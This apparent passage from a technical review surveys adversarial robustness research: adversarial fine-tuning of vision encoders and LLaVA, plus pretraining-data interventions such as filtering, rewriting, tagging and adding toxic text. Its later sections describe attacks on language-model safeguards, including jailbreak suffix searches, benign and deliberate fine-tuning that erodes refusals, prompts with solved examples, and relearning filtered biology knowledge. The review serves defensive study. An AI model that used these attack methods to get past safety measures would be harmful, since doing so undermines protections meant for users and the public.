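| CLIP | 62.0% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| AdvFLYP without regularisation | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with logit-level regularisation | 53.9% | 37.4% |
| AdvFLYP with feature-level regularisation | 57.5% | 35.0% |
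| AdvFLYP with both | 55.8% | 37.7% |

Logit-level regularisation adds 2.5 points of robust accuracy but slightly lowers clean accuracy, while feature-level regularisation adds 3.2 points of clean accuracy and leaves robustness almost unchanged. The team suggests that attacks on noisy web pairs badly distort the image features, and that the feature-level term keeps this distortion from damaging the encoder during training.

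With both regularisers, increasing the data from 100,000 to one million pairs also raised robust accuracy from 31.8 to 37.7 percent and clean accuracy from 53.7 to 55.8 percent. The gains had not levelled off at one million pairs.

FARE's 11-point deficit in the table is probably due to how it was trained. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* trains every model at 1/255 with only two attack steps. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained at 1/255 with ten steps, FARE and TeCoA were almost equally robust on 13 datasets, at 38.0 and 38.2 percent.

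AdvFLYP differs from TeCoA in its loss, text and images, but further experiments help separate their effects. Using the contrastive loss on ImageNet with ordinary class labels gave 31.2 percent robust accuracy, slightly less than TeCoA's 32.2. This loss is at some disadvantage there because a batch of 256 ImageNet images contains about 33 pairs from the same class, and it treats their identical captions as wrong matches. With generated captions for the ImageNet images and both regularisers, the contrastive loss reached 36.9 percent, compared with 33.9 for TeCoA with both regularisers. Replacing the captioned ImageNet images with web data added less than one point, so most of the improvement seems to come from having a separate description for each image rather than from the web images.

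### Captioning and question answering

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* applies a similar idea to LLaVA. The method, DAFT, keeps FARE's feature term and compares each attacked image with its own caption c and with c⁻, the most similar wrong caption in the batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAFT}}=\max\big(0,\;\cos(\phi(z),\psi(c^-))-\cos(\phi(z),\psi(c))+a\big)+\gamma\,\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

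The caption term uses a = 0.2, so it disappears once the right caption leads by at least 0.2. The weight γ is 0.5, and the attack maximises the whole expression within its budget. The choice of wrong caption is essential. When the team used the least similar caption instead, the task was too easy and the model's robust accuracy on classification was 0.2 percent.

The team trained encoders with DAFT and competing methods on COCO, which has human-written captions, and then tested each one in LLaVA. Each cell gives the average score on unaltered images, followed by the average scores under attacks of size 2/255 and 4/255.

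| Encoder | Captioning (2 datasets) | Question answering (4 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 102.4 / 5.9 / 3.1 | 55.3% / 2.5% / 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 64.7 / 26.6 / 20.9 | 43.0% / 26.1% / 21.3% |
| FARE | 82.7 / 39.2 / 30.6 | 48.1% / 29.0% / 23.6% |
| DAFT | 80.8 / 41.5 / 32.7 | 47.5% / 30.1% / 24.5% |

Under attack, DAFT beats FARE by about two points in captioning and one in question answering, but it does slightly worse on unaltered images. Both beat TeCoA by a much larger margin. COCO is also one of the two captioning tests, but DAFT's advantage was similar on the other, Flickr30k.

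At 2/255, the feature term alone, which is FARE, gave a captioning score of 39.2, while the caption term alone gave 30.1. On zero-shot classification, robust accuracy was 37.7 percent with the feature term alone, 33.7 percent with the caption term alone, and 38.9 percent with DAFT. When the caption term used an ordinary contrastive loss, close to QT-AFT's, robust accuracy on classification was 35.2 percent, lower than without captions. QT-AFT's gain from captions may therefore depend on its larger training set or on the weight it gives each term.

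*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning* also reports a large drop, to 26.5 percent on classification, when class labels replace the captions. But the three averages for that variant are identical to those for PMG-AFT in the main results, so the comparison may involve more than replacing captions with labels. In Waseda and colleagues' version of the test, adding labels to FARE did not worsen the results.

### Which choice matters most

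The published scores do not allow a direct ranking, because the studies trained and tested their models differently.

| Study | Encoder | Training data | Training budget and attack steps | Test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 2/255 or 4/255, 10 steps | Two from AutoAttack, 2/255 and 4/255 |
| Waseda and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet with generated captions | 4/255, 10 steps | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
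| *Finetune Like You Pretrain* | ViT-B/32 | Web pairs (ImageNet for earlier methods) | 1/255, 2 steps | PGD, CW and AutoAttack, 1/255 to 4/255 |
| *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning* | ViT-L/14 | COCO | 4/255, 10 steps | Two from AutoAttack, 2/255 and 4/255 |

AdvFLYP's robust accuracy drops from 37.7 percent at a perturbation budget of 1/255 to 4.0 percent at 4/255, where QT-AFT scored 25.8 percent. This gap doesn't show that QT-AFT is better, because AdvFLYP wasn't trained against attacks that large. The choice of test attack can matter as much as the budget. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, the TGA-ZSR method had 37.9 percent accuracy under PGD and 0.07 percent under AutoAttack.

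Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026) compared the methods more evenly in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 with each method on CC3M, a large set of captioned web images, and tested on 16 datasets using two of AutoAttack's attacks with perturbations of up to 2/255.

| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 50.9% | 25.9% |
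| AdvFLYP | 57.0% | 29.0% |
| FARE | 59.4% | 30.1% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| QT-AFT | 60.0% | 32.6% |
| TRAG (their own method) | 61.8% | 35.1% |

On the same data, AdvFLYP no longer leads and does slightly worse than FARE. Following CLIP's pretraining recipe is evidently not enough to beat methods that stay close to the original features. Every method that outperforms TeCoA here uses the original CLIP as a reference during training.

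Using the original encoder as a reference, through a regulariser, looks like the most important of the three choices. In another test by Cui and colleagues, on ImageNet with a ViT-B/32, TeCoA had 49.2 percent clean and 26.3 percent robust accuracy. Adding a feature-matching term to a class-label loss gave 58.7 and 34.4 percent, although the training schedule also differed. DAFT's ablation supports this, since the feature term contributes more than the captions. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, however, both regularisers together added only 1.7 points to TeCoA's robustness, less than captions did. Its feature term compares the two encoders on the attacked image, whereas FARE's matches the new encoder's features to CLIP's features for the unaltered image, which may be a better target.

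The text is the next most important factor. Adding captions to a method that already has a regulariser improves results by roughly one to three points. The amount of data may matter more than either factor, since AdvFLYP gained six points from a tenfold increase, but no other study varied it. Switching from a classification loss to a contrastive one had no effect by itself.

The best regulariser also depends on how the encoder is used. In Cui and colleagues' classification tests with a ViT-L/14, AGFT, a method that matches CLIP's predictions rather than its features, was more robust than FARE (46.8 versus 45.0 percent). But when the encoders were used in LLaVA with the language model unchanged, AGFT scored 38.4 on COCO captioning under the study's stronger attack, while FARE scored 70.1.

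## Experiments with adversarial fine-tuning for a single image task

FARE and similar methods are designed to keep an encoder useful for many tasks, but often a developer has a pretrained backbone and a labelled dataset and needs only one classifier. The obvious approach is to fine-tune all the weights with adversarial training. This usually works if the backbone was adversarially pretrained. Most public backbones were not, and fine-tuning them this way sometimes produces a classifier that is barely better than guessing.

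### Suboptimal transfer

Ngnawé and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned two ordinary transformers, a ViT and a Swin, on five datasets with attack budgets from 1/255 to 9/255. Even at 1/255, accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) was up to 14 percent lower than after fine-tuning without attacks. At 4/255, it was at least 10 percent lower in every case. They call this failure suboptimal transfer, and its severity depends heavily on the task. At 4/255, the Swin's clean accuracy was 80.0 percent on Caltech-256 but only 7.7 percent on FGVC-Aircraft, a dataset of 100 similar-looking aircraft variants.

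The models that failed started learning late. In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rises from the first epoch. With attacks at 4/255, accuracy took about 10 of the 50 epochs to pass 5 percent on Caltech-256, about 25 on Stanford Cars and more than 30 on FGVC-Aircraft. Longer delays correlated very strongly (above 0.9) with larger losses in final accuracy. The delay may not be the whole cause of these losses, since a hard task could both slow learning and lower final accuracy.

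During adversarial fine-tuning of Swin on Stanford Cars, the loss on unaltered images stayed almost equal to the loss on attacked images for about 20 epochs. A network that gives nearly the same answer for every image would show this pattern, because an attack can't change an answer that doesn't depend on the image. Attacks make an ordinary backbone's features unreliable, as in the failed instruction tuning of LLaVA, so ignoring those features may at first be the easiest way to reduce the loss.

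### Raising the budget gradually

Epsilon-Scheduling, the remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose, lets the model learn the task before it faces strong attacks. If ε_g is the target budget, the budget in epoch t is

$$\epsilon(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\epsilon_g & T_1\le t<T_2\\[4pt] \epsilon_g & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37 in a run of 50 epochs. With a target of 4/255, the model trains on unaltered images for the first 12 epochs, and the perturbation budget then rises to 1.28/255 in epoch 20 and the full 4/255 in epoch 37. They chose 12 because Swin needed 11 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on FGVC-Aircraft to reach 90 percent of its final accuracy, and 37 because the delay under a fixed budget ended around that epoch on average.

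They tested the schedule on six ordinary backbones: a ViT, a Swin, two convolutional networks (ConvNeXt and ResNet-50), and CLIP versions of the ViT and ConvNeXt. The datasets were Caltech-256, Stanford Cars, FGVC-Aircraft, Stanford Dogs (120 breeds) and CUB-200 (200 bird species). The learning rates had been tuned for the fixed budget, which should, if anything, have favoured that budget. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in percent, averaged over the five datasets.

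| Backbone | Fixed, 4/255 | Schedule, 4/255 | Fixed, 8/255 | Schedule, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 37.3 / 16.9 | 71.0 / 22.7 | 15.6 / 5.8 | 63.9 / 11.6 |
| Swin | 56.4 / 32.1 | 79.8 / 39.5 | 35.6 / 14.2 | 72.6 / 22.9 |
| ConvNeXt | 61.1 / 37.6 | 84.1 / 45.7 | 19.8 / 9.6 | 79.0 / 28.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.3 / 17.0 | 67.8 / 20.1 | 22.9 / 8.8 | 55.6 / 10.5 |
| CLIP ViT | 12.7 / 5.7 | 73.8 / 39.1 | 8.6 / 3.1 | 68.6 / 24.9 |
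| CLIP ConvNeXt | 24.1 / 14.4 | 80.7 / 49.1 | 14.0 / 7.4 | 76.4 / 32.2 |

The two CLIP backbones do worst of the six with a fixed budget, but CLIP ConvNeXt has the highest robust accuracy with the schedule. A developer who tried only a fixed budget would wrongly conclude that CLIP is a poor starting point.

The schedule improved expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets up to the target, in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset at both targets. It did not always improve robust accuracy at the full budget. At 4/255, fixed-budget training did better in nine of the 30 combinations, and it reached at least 56 percent clean accuracy in all nine. The schedule therefore helps most where fixed-budget training fails to learn the task. These scores come from the self-adjusting PGD in AutoAttack. On the few Swin models also tested with full AutoAttack, robust accuracy with the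 schedule was only about a point lower.

The budget has to increase gradually. When it jumped from zero to 4/255 at epoch 12 for Swin on Stanford Cars, clean accuracy fell to 1.9 percent, compared with 84.7 percent under the standard schedule. Training also often failed when the budget was drawn at random for each epoch, probably because some early epochs then had strong attacks.

The standard values of T₁ and T₂ do not always give the highest robust accuracy. On Stanford Cars, starting the increase at epoch 5 and finishing at epoch 25 raised Swin's robust accuracy from 43.2 percent under the standard schedule to 48.6 percent, but lowered its clean accuracy by 3.6 points.

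### Earlier methods for robust backbones

Three methods from 2023 are instead designed to keep an already robust backbone robust while the model learns a new task.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, first tried two common ways of preserving the robustness learned in pretraining: keeping the features close to the original ones, and continuing to train on some of the pretraining data. Neither improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 or Caltech-256. Their own method uses the batch normalisation layers of a ResNet-50, which rescale each feature by its mean and standard deviation. Half of each batch of attacked images goes through the network as usual, with statistics computed from the current images. The other half goes through a copy that has the same weights but uses statistics saved from pretraining. Both halves update the shared weights, and the developer keeps only the first network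 after training.

TWINS raised clean accuracy by an average of 2.2 points across five datasets, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 by an average of 1.2 points. Part of the gain comes from steadier training. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD peaked at 31.4 percent with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning and then fell to 28.5 percent, while TWINS peaked at 31.6 percent and ended at 31.1 percent. Saving the best checkpoint from each run would have reduced the gap from 2.6 points to 0.2.

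Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, traced the difficulty to a conflict between two goals. They found that the weight changes that reduce the loss on unaltered images often point in very different directions from those that make predictions stable under attack. AutoLoRa therefore gives the first goal its own small set of weights, a LoRA branch. LoRA adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, so it needs few new parameters (here under 5 percent of the backbone's). With x′ for the attacked version of image x, the loss is

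$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\theta+BA}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x'),f_{\theta+BA}(x)\big)$$

The first term does not update the backbone's weights θ. The backbone learns from attacked images and, through the last term, from the branch's predictions on unaltered images. If a is the share of unaltered training images that the branch classifies correctly, then λ₁ = 1 − a and λ₂ = 6a, so the emphasis moves towards robustness as the branch improves. The developer discards the branch after training. With a ResNet-50, AutoLoRa beat TWINS by 0.3 to 3.0 points under AutoAttack on six datasets, though its clean accuracy was slightly lower on three of them.

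Xu and colleagues also tried an ordinary ResNet-18, and their results already showed signs of suboptimal transfer. On CIFAR-100, a standard method similar to TRADES reached only 30.6 percent clean accuracy, while AutoLoRa reached 56.4 percent. On a texture dataset, however, AutoLoRa reached only 26.5 percent, against 48.7 percent from a robust backbone.

Robust linear initialisation (RoLI) changes the starting weights of the output layer, which are normally random. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, first train this layer alone on attacked images, with the robust backbone frozen, and then begin adversarial fine-tuning. With a robust Swin and full fine-tuning, RoLI raised average clean accuracy on five datasets from 76.3 to 84.0 percent and robust accuracy under PGD at 8/255 from 40.0 to 46.3 percent.

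Much of that improvement comes from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy rose from 24.8 to 45.6 percent. The average gain on the other four datasets was 2.6 points. The linear probe alone reached 45.5 percent on Stanford Dogs, so the second stage added almost nothing there. Stanford Dogs consists of ImageNet pictures, which probably explains why the backbone's features needed so little adjustment.

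RoLI requires two rounds of adversarial training, but a version that uses less compute, with an output layer trained on unaltered images, provides part of the benefit. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy was 49.1 percent with a random output layer, 52.9 percent with this version and 55.4 percent with RoLI.

Hua and colleagues also report that RoLI beats TWINS and AutoLoRa, but they used a Swin for RoLI and ResNet-50s for the other two. Even with a randomly initialized output layer, their Swin had slightly higher average robust accuracy than AutoLoRa's ResNet-50 (40.0 versus 39.3 percent), so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

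### A defence for shared encoders

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) considers an attacker who has never seen the finished classifier. The attacker downloads a public encoder and uses it to create perturbations meant to mislead any classifier built on it, whatever the task. This threat is realistic but weaker than the one in the experiments above, where the attacker computes gradients through the finished classifier for every image.

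Their defence, ZePAD, combines three encoders. Two are public encoders with different self-supervised pretraining, which the developer fine-tunes against attacks. The developer trains the third on unaltered local data. Each has its own output layers, and a weighted average of their predictions gives the final answer. If m is the highest probability that an encoder's classifier gives to any class, its weight is proportional to

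$$c=m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

If one classifier has a top probability of 0.9 and the other two have 0.5, the first gets about 75 percent of the weight. The idea is that the adversarially tuned encoders will be more confident on attacked images and the third encoder on unaltered ones.

Lei and colleagues tested ZePAD on small ResNet-18 encoders with 11 kinds of self-supervised pretraining, using perturbations of up to 10/255. They adversarially tuned encoders on CIFAR-10 and tested them on traffic signs to see whether one round of tuning would protect other tasks. Average clean accuracy was 83.3 percent, compared with 79.2 percent for a single undefended encoder, and robust accuracy rose from 17.2 to 55.0 percent. When they tuned and tested on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, robust accuracy rose from 13.1 to 87.0 percent.

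Much of the protection may come from using encoders that the attacker did not target. In one test on animal images, a single undefended encoder had 35.5 percent robust accuracy. Combining three encoders without any adversarial tuning raised this to 59.4 percent, and adding the tuning raised it to 74.7 percent. The claim of "zero sacrifice" is also too strong, because average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.8 to 92.9 percent in a harder test where the attacker knew both public encoders.

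Even in this harder test, which Lei and colleagues call white-box, the attacker does not have the complete system's weights. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, could try to make the ordinary third encoder confidently wrong, which would lead the formula to give that encoder more weight. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues found that LLaVA became much easier to attack when they added an ordinary CLIP encoder beside a robust one. ZePAD's 87 percent is therefore not comparable with RoLI's 46 percent.

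### Choosing the backbone, the budget and the weights to update

Liu and colleagues called robust pretraining "indispensable" after comparing starting weights for a ResNet-50. On Stanford Dogs, robust accuracy was 3.6 percent from random weights, 13.3 percent from an ordinary backbone and 19.8 percent from a robust one. These runs all used a fixed budget, however, and later experiments by Ngnawé and colleagues allow a fairer comparison. The table gives clean and robust accuracy, in percent, for ConvNeXt models at 4/255.

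| Pretraining | Budget | FGVC-Aircraft | Caltech-256 | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ImageNet | Fixed | 7.6 / 4.5 | 83.3 / 61.5 | 69.6 / 43.2 |
| Ordinary, ImageNet | Schedule | 78.4 / 38.0 | 89.4 / 61.5 | 88.9 / 57.7 |
| CLIP | Fixed | 3.1 / 2.5 | 61.8 / 42.1 | 2.8 / 1.6 |
| CLIP | Schedule | 81.7 / 50.7 | 81.2 / 52.7 | 90.9 / 74.1 |
| Adversarial, ImageNet | Fixed | 78.3 / 62.0 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 86.1 / 68.4 |
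| Adversarial, ImageNet | Schedule | 80.2 / 49.7 | 87.9 / 66.9 | 88.4 / 63.9 |

A robust backbone is usually the best choice for robust accuracy. It leads by more than 11 points on FGVC-Aircraft, even against CLIP with the schedule. But CLIP is clearly better on Stanford Cars, so robust pretraining is not essential. The best budget also depends on the backbone. The schedule helped ordinary backbones, but it lowered the robust ConvNeXt's robust accuracy on all three datasets, including by 12 points on FGVC-Aircraft, probably because the early epochs without attacks eroded the robustness it already had.

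The best choice of weights to update also depends on the backbone. With an ordinary backbone and a fixed budget, Hua and colleagues got the best results from full fine-tuning. On Caltech-256, none of the methods that update only a small set of weights reached 20 percent robust accuracy, and linear probing stayed below 5 percent. With a robust backbone and a random output layer, updating only the output layer and the bias terms (constants added in each layer) gave the best average, 43.7 percent, compared with 40.0 for full fine-tuning and 37.5 for linear probing. With RoLI instead of a random output layer, full fine-tuning again gave the best results.

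Linear probing was the best of the methods with a random output layer on Caltech-256 and Stanford Dogs. Hua and colleagues found that the closer ordinary linear probing comes to ordinary full fine-tuning in clean accuracy, the better adversarial linear probing does relative to adversarial full fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.90 across 51 models). A developer can therefore run the two ordinary versions first, which takes less compute, to predict how the adversarial versions will compare. But a linear probe depends on the backbone's own robustness, which may not extend to larger attacks. On Stanford Dogs, linear probing led under AutoAttack at 4/255, the budget used in pretraining, but fell behind most of the other methods at 8/255.

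Updating fewer weights saves little time, because generating the attacks takes most of the compute. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, found that adversarial full fine-tuning of a robust Swin on Caltech-256 took 13.5 hours, while adversarial linear probing took 12.0 hours. Using one attack step instead of seven cut training time to about a quarter and lowered robust accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points at 4/255 and 1.4 points at 8/255. Training from scratch with one-step attacks often leads to a sudden loss of all robustness to stronger attacks. Starting from the robust backbone, full fine-tuning avoided this loss at 8/255, and linear probing did so even at 32/255.

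Ngnawé and colleagues tested their schedule only with full fine-tuning, so they leave open whether it would also make LoRA and similar methods work from an ordinary backbone.

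## Experiments that change what language models are pretrained on

Adversarial pretraining of image models alters the pixels of the training images, while researchers working on language models have mostly changed the content of the pretraining data. Web text includes a lot of harmful material, which developers can remove, keep, add to, or rewrite with an explanation of what is wrong with it.

Developers commonly remove some kinds of content from pretraining data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers filtered sexual content and sensitive personal data out of the language model's pretraining corpus, and they plan to add filters for individual harms. But experiments on removing content seem to conflict, since it made models harder to attack in some and weakened their safeguards in others.

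In an early experiment, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues (2023) kept unwanted text in the training data and scored text by how well it fitted people's preferences. They trained models to predict text conditional on its score, so that a user could later ask for text with a good score. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Pretraining* that models of around 100 million parameters produced less toxic text with this method than with fine-tuning.

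### Filtering, rewriting and tagging

Maini and colleagues combined removal, rewriting and marking to train SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored the pretraining data for harmfulness, from 0 (safe) to 5, using both a small classifier trained on 10,000 texts that GPT-4 had rated and a larger language model. Each text got the higher of the two scores, so that they would miss little harmful text.

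A language model rewrote texts scoring 1 to 3, keeping the facts but adding context. In one example, a web page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The rewritten texts totaled more than 100 billion tokens. Texts scoring 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant refuses and explains why. The team then turned these dialogues into educational articles, which they call moral education data.

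They also inserted a special token, the harmfulness tag, at random positions in unsafe passages, where it made up 5 percent of each passage's length. The tag never appears in safe text, so the model learns to predict it where text is harmful.

SafeBeam, a decoding method, uses these predictions while the model is writing. Ordinary beam search keeps the k likeliest partial responses, extends each with several possible next tokens, and again keeps the k likeliest. Before that last selection, SafeBeam computes the probability that the next token of each extended response would be the harmfulness tag, and it discards the half with the highest probabilities. With k = 2 and ten possible tokens for each response, there are 20 candidates. SafeBeam drops the ten with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the two likeliest of the rest. It always drops exactly half of the candidates, even if all of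 them are harmless or all are dangerous. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without SafeBeam.

The main reported result is a fall in attack success rate from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. These rates measure how well the models keep refusing harmful requests after benign fine-tuning. All of the models first had post-training that included examples of refusals, after which they almost never complied with harmful requests, whatever their pretraining. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested them on plain harmful requests from four standard collections, without jailbreaks.

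| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after fine-tuning on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags | About 8% |

Removing unsafe text without making other changes made the result worse, raising the rate by five points. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never exposed to unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The rise is weaker evidence than the later drop to 20.0 percent, because the filtered model also had less varied training data and two separately pretrained models can differ by chance. Maini and colleagues describe moral education as the largest gain, but in their figures it lowered the rate by 5.1 points, while the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5.

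The drop from 20.0 to about 8 percent is larger than either of the earlier drops, and they credit it to the tags. They do not say whether the tagged model also used SafeBeam in this comparison, so some of the gain may come from decoding rather than pretraining. A model with standard pretraining, given tags only in post-training, had a rate of about 30 percent. That model apparently also lacked the rewritten text and refusals, so the gap between 30 and 8 percent is not due to the tags alone.

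Safety pretraining did make a difference before any post-training. When the team rewrote harmful requests as unfinished texts for the models to complete, attacks succeeded 44 percent of the time against the standard model and 11 percent of the time against the safety-pretrained one.

### Adding toxic text

If removing harmful text can weaken a model's safeguards, adding some might strengthen them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Their reasoning starts from the idea that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations. When there are more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

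$$\mathcal{E}_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares its direction with another concept. In a toy network with 12 features and only four dimensions, features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and became less so as the team added examples of them. If toxicity is rare in a language model's training data, an attempt to suppress it may therefore disturb unrelated concepts.

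They then pretrained language models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, a cleaned set of web pages, mixed with posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0 and 25 percent of the data. The amount of C4 text was the same for every model. With 25 percent 4chan data, linear classifiers applied to the model's activations recognised toxic text about one percentage point better on average.

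To use this clearer representation, Li, Chen and colleagues applied activation steering, which shifts activations in selected parts of the network away from toxicity each time the model produces a token. Without steering, the model's text scored 41.4 out of 100 for toxicity when it was pretrained on clean data and 49.5 when it was pretrained with 10 percent toxic data. Medium steering lowered these scores to 28.3 and 8.2, respectively.

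Steering also raises the model's prediction loss on ordinary text, so a fair comparison requires similar losses. Strong steering of the clean-data model gave a toxicity of 19.8 and a loss of 2.88, while medium steering of the toxic-data model gave 8.2 and 2.85. Training on toxic data therefore improved the trade-off between toxicity and loss. Toxicity after DPO was also lower with 10 percent toxic data (27.5) than with clean data (38.9). After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was less than two points.

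The evidence about jailbreaks is much thinner. Li, Chen and colleagues ran the automated search for jailbreak suffixes on 200 harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| 10 percent toxic | 82% | 38.5% |

Without steering, toxic data gave no protection. With steering, the attack succeeded 7.5 points less often on the toxic-data model, but on 200 requests that gap is only about one and a half standard errors and could easily be chance. Strong steering also raised that model's prediction loss to 3.23, versus 2.88 for the clean-data model, so some attacks may have failed because the model was writing worse text overall. The team did not run the attack on the DPO versions, which would have been closer to an ordinary chatbot.

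### Removing specialised knowledge

The strongest results for removing data come from O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each.

The filter works in two stages because running a classifier on hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of compute. The first stage looks for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 papers on the target topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the data, and more than 90 percent did. In the second stage, a classifier judges the full text of each remaining document. The full pipeline used less than 1 percent as much compute as training. A stronger version skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist catches, 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. To keep the amount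 of training equal, the team repeated some of the remaining text.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of them right without any knowledge of the subject, so they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the model trained on unfiltered data scored 43.2 percent and the model trained with the stronger filter scored 34.7 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. When the models had to judge each answer separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed, at 45.7 percent without a filter and 44.7 percent with the two-stage filter.

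The team then tried to extract the knowledge through the prompt. One attack placed 16 solved questions before the real one, and another added an optimised string of tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activations on harmful text. Filtering resisted the optimised strings better than circuit breaking did, but was weaker against the solved questions. Models with both defences resisted the solved questions and attacks on the activations better than models with filtering alone.

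After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, the filtered models still lacked knowledge of the removed subject, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. They were also more than ten times as resistant as the post-training baselines to deliberate fine-tuning on that subject. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training data, since WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

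The team also had a language model write false versions of the biology papers and mixed them into the last part of pretraining. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' test scores instead of lowering them. The team suspects that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### Relearning what the filter removed

In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) repeated the basic finding with medicine, which they removed from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while trying to preserve biology. Their best version replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder instead of dropping whole documents. The largest model then learned medicine only as well as if it had been trained with 7,000 times less compute. Dropping whole documents gave a factor of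 about 30.

They also fine-tuned the models on medical papers until the models predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. Models trained with token filtering needed 13 times as many tokens as models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to replace its representations of a subject with noise. Models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

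In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also filtered medicine out of the pretraining data. Their model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, equal to roughly 0.0005 percent of its pretraining text, to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million tokens, but that test measured whether they could answer difficult questions. Learning enough to do that is probably much harder than picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which is enough to improve a model's predictions.

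Glarou and Jaggi's own method uses some of the removed documents during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step in the opposite direction on medical text, to make that text harder for the model to predict. The billion-parameter model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 at 113 million parameters. Applying RMU to the filtered billion-parameter model after pretraining raised the number of tokens it needed only to 150,000. Glarou and Jaggi's method harmed performance on biology slightly more than filtering did, but barely changed the loss on general web text. However, 2 million tokens is still very little text for a determined attacker to collect.

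Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) re-tested O'Brien and colleagues' models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and found that the filtered model's advantage under fine-tuning can vanish or even reverse. Removing information therefore cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. The new runs were much shorter than 10,000 steps, however, and the result does not address how much knowledge the filtered models contain before fine-tuning.

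### Knowledge and behaviour

O'Brien and colleagues offer a hypothesis for why filtering helped their models but hurt those of Maini and colleagues. Specialised knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents can't easily reconstruct it. A tendency to insult people or go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts, so a model can acquire it from many kinds of text. The model may also need examples of harmful behaviour to learn what to avoid.

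The studies also measure success differently, which by itself explains some of the conflict between their results. If a model pretrained on filtered data agrees to help with a dangerous experiment but then writes nonsense, the response counts as a failure in a test of refusals and as a success in a test of whether the model lacks dangerous knowledge.

To test the hypothesis, O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on standard data and one on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. On 250 harmful requests, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning attacks and substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. This fits the hypothesis, but the models were a quarter of the size of the biology models and differed from them in training data and post-training. A cleaner test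 would train two copies of a model, filtering knowledge from one's data and toxic behaviour from the other's, then run the same attacks on both.

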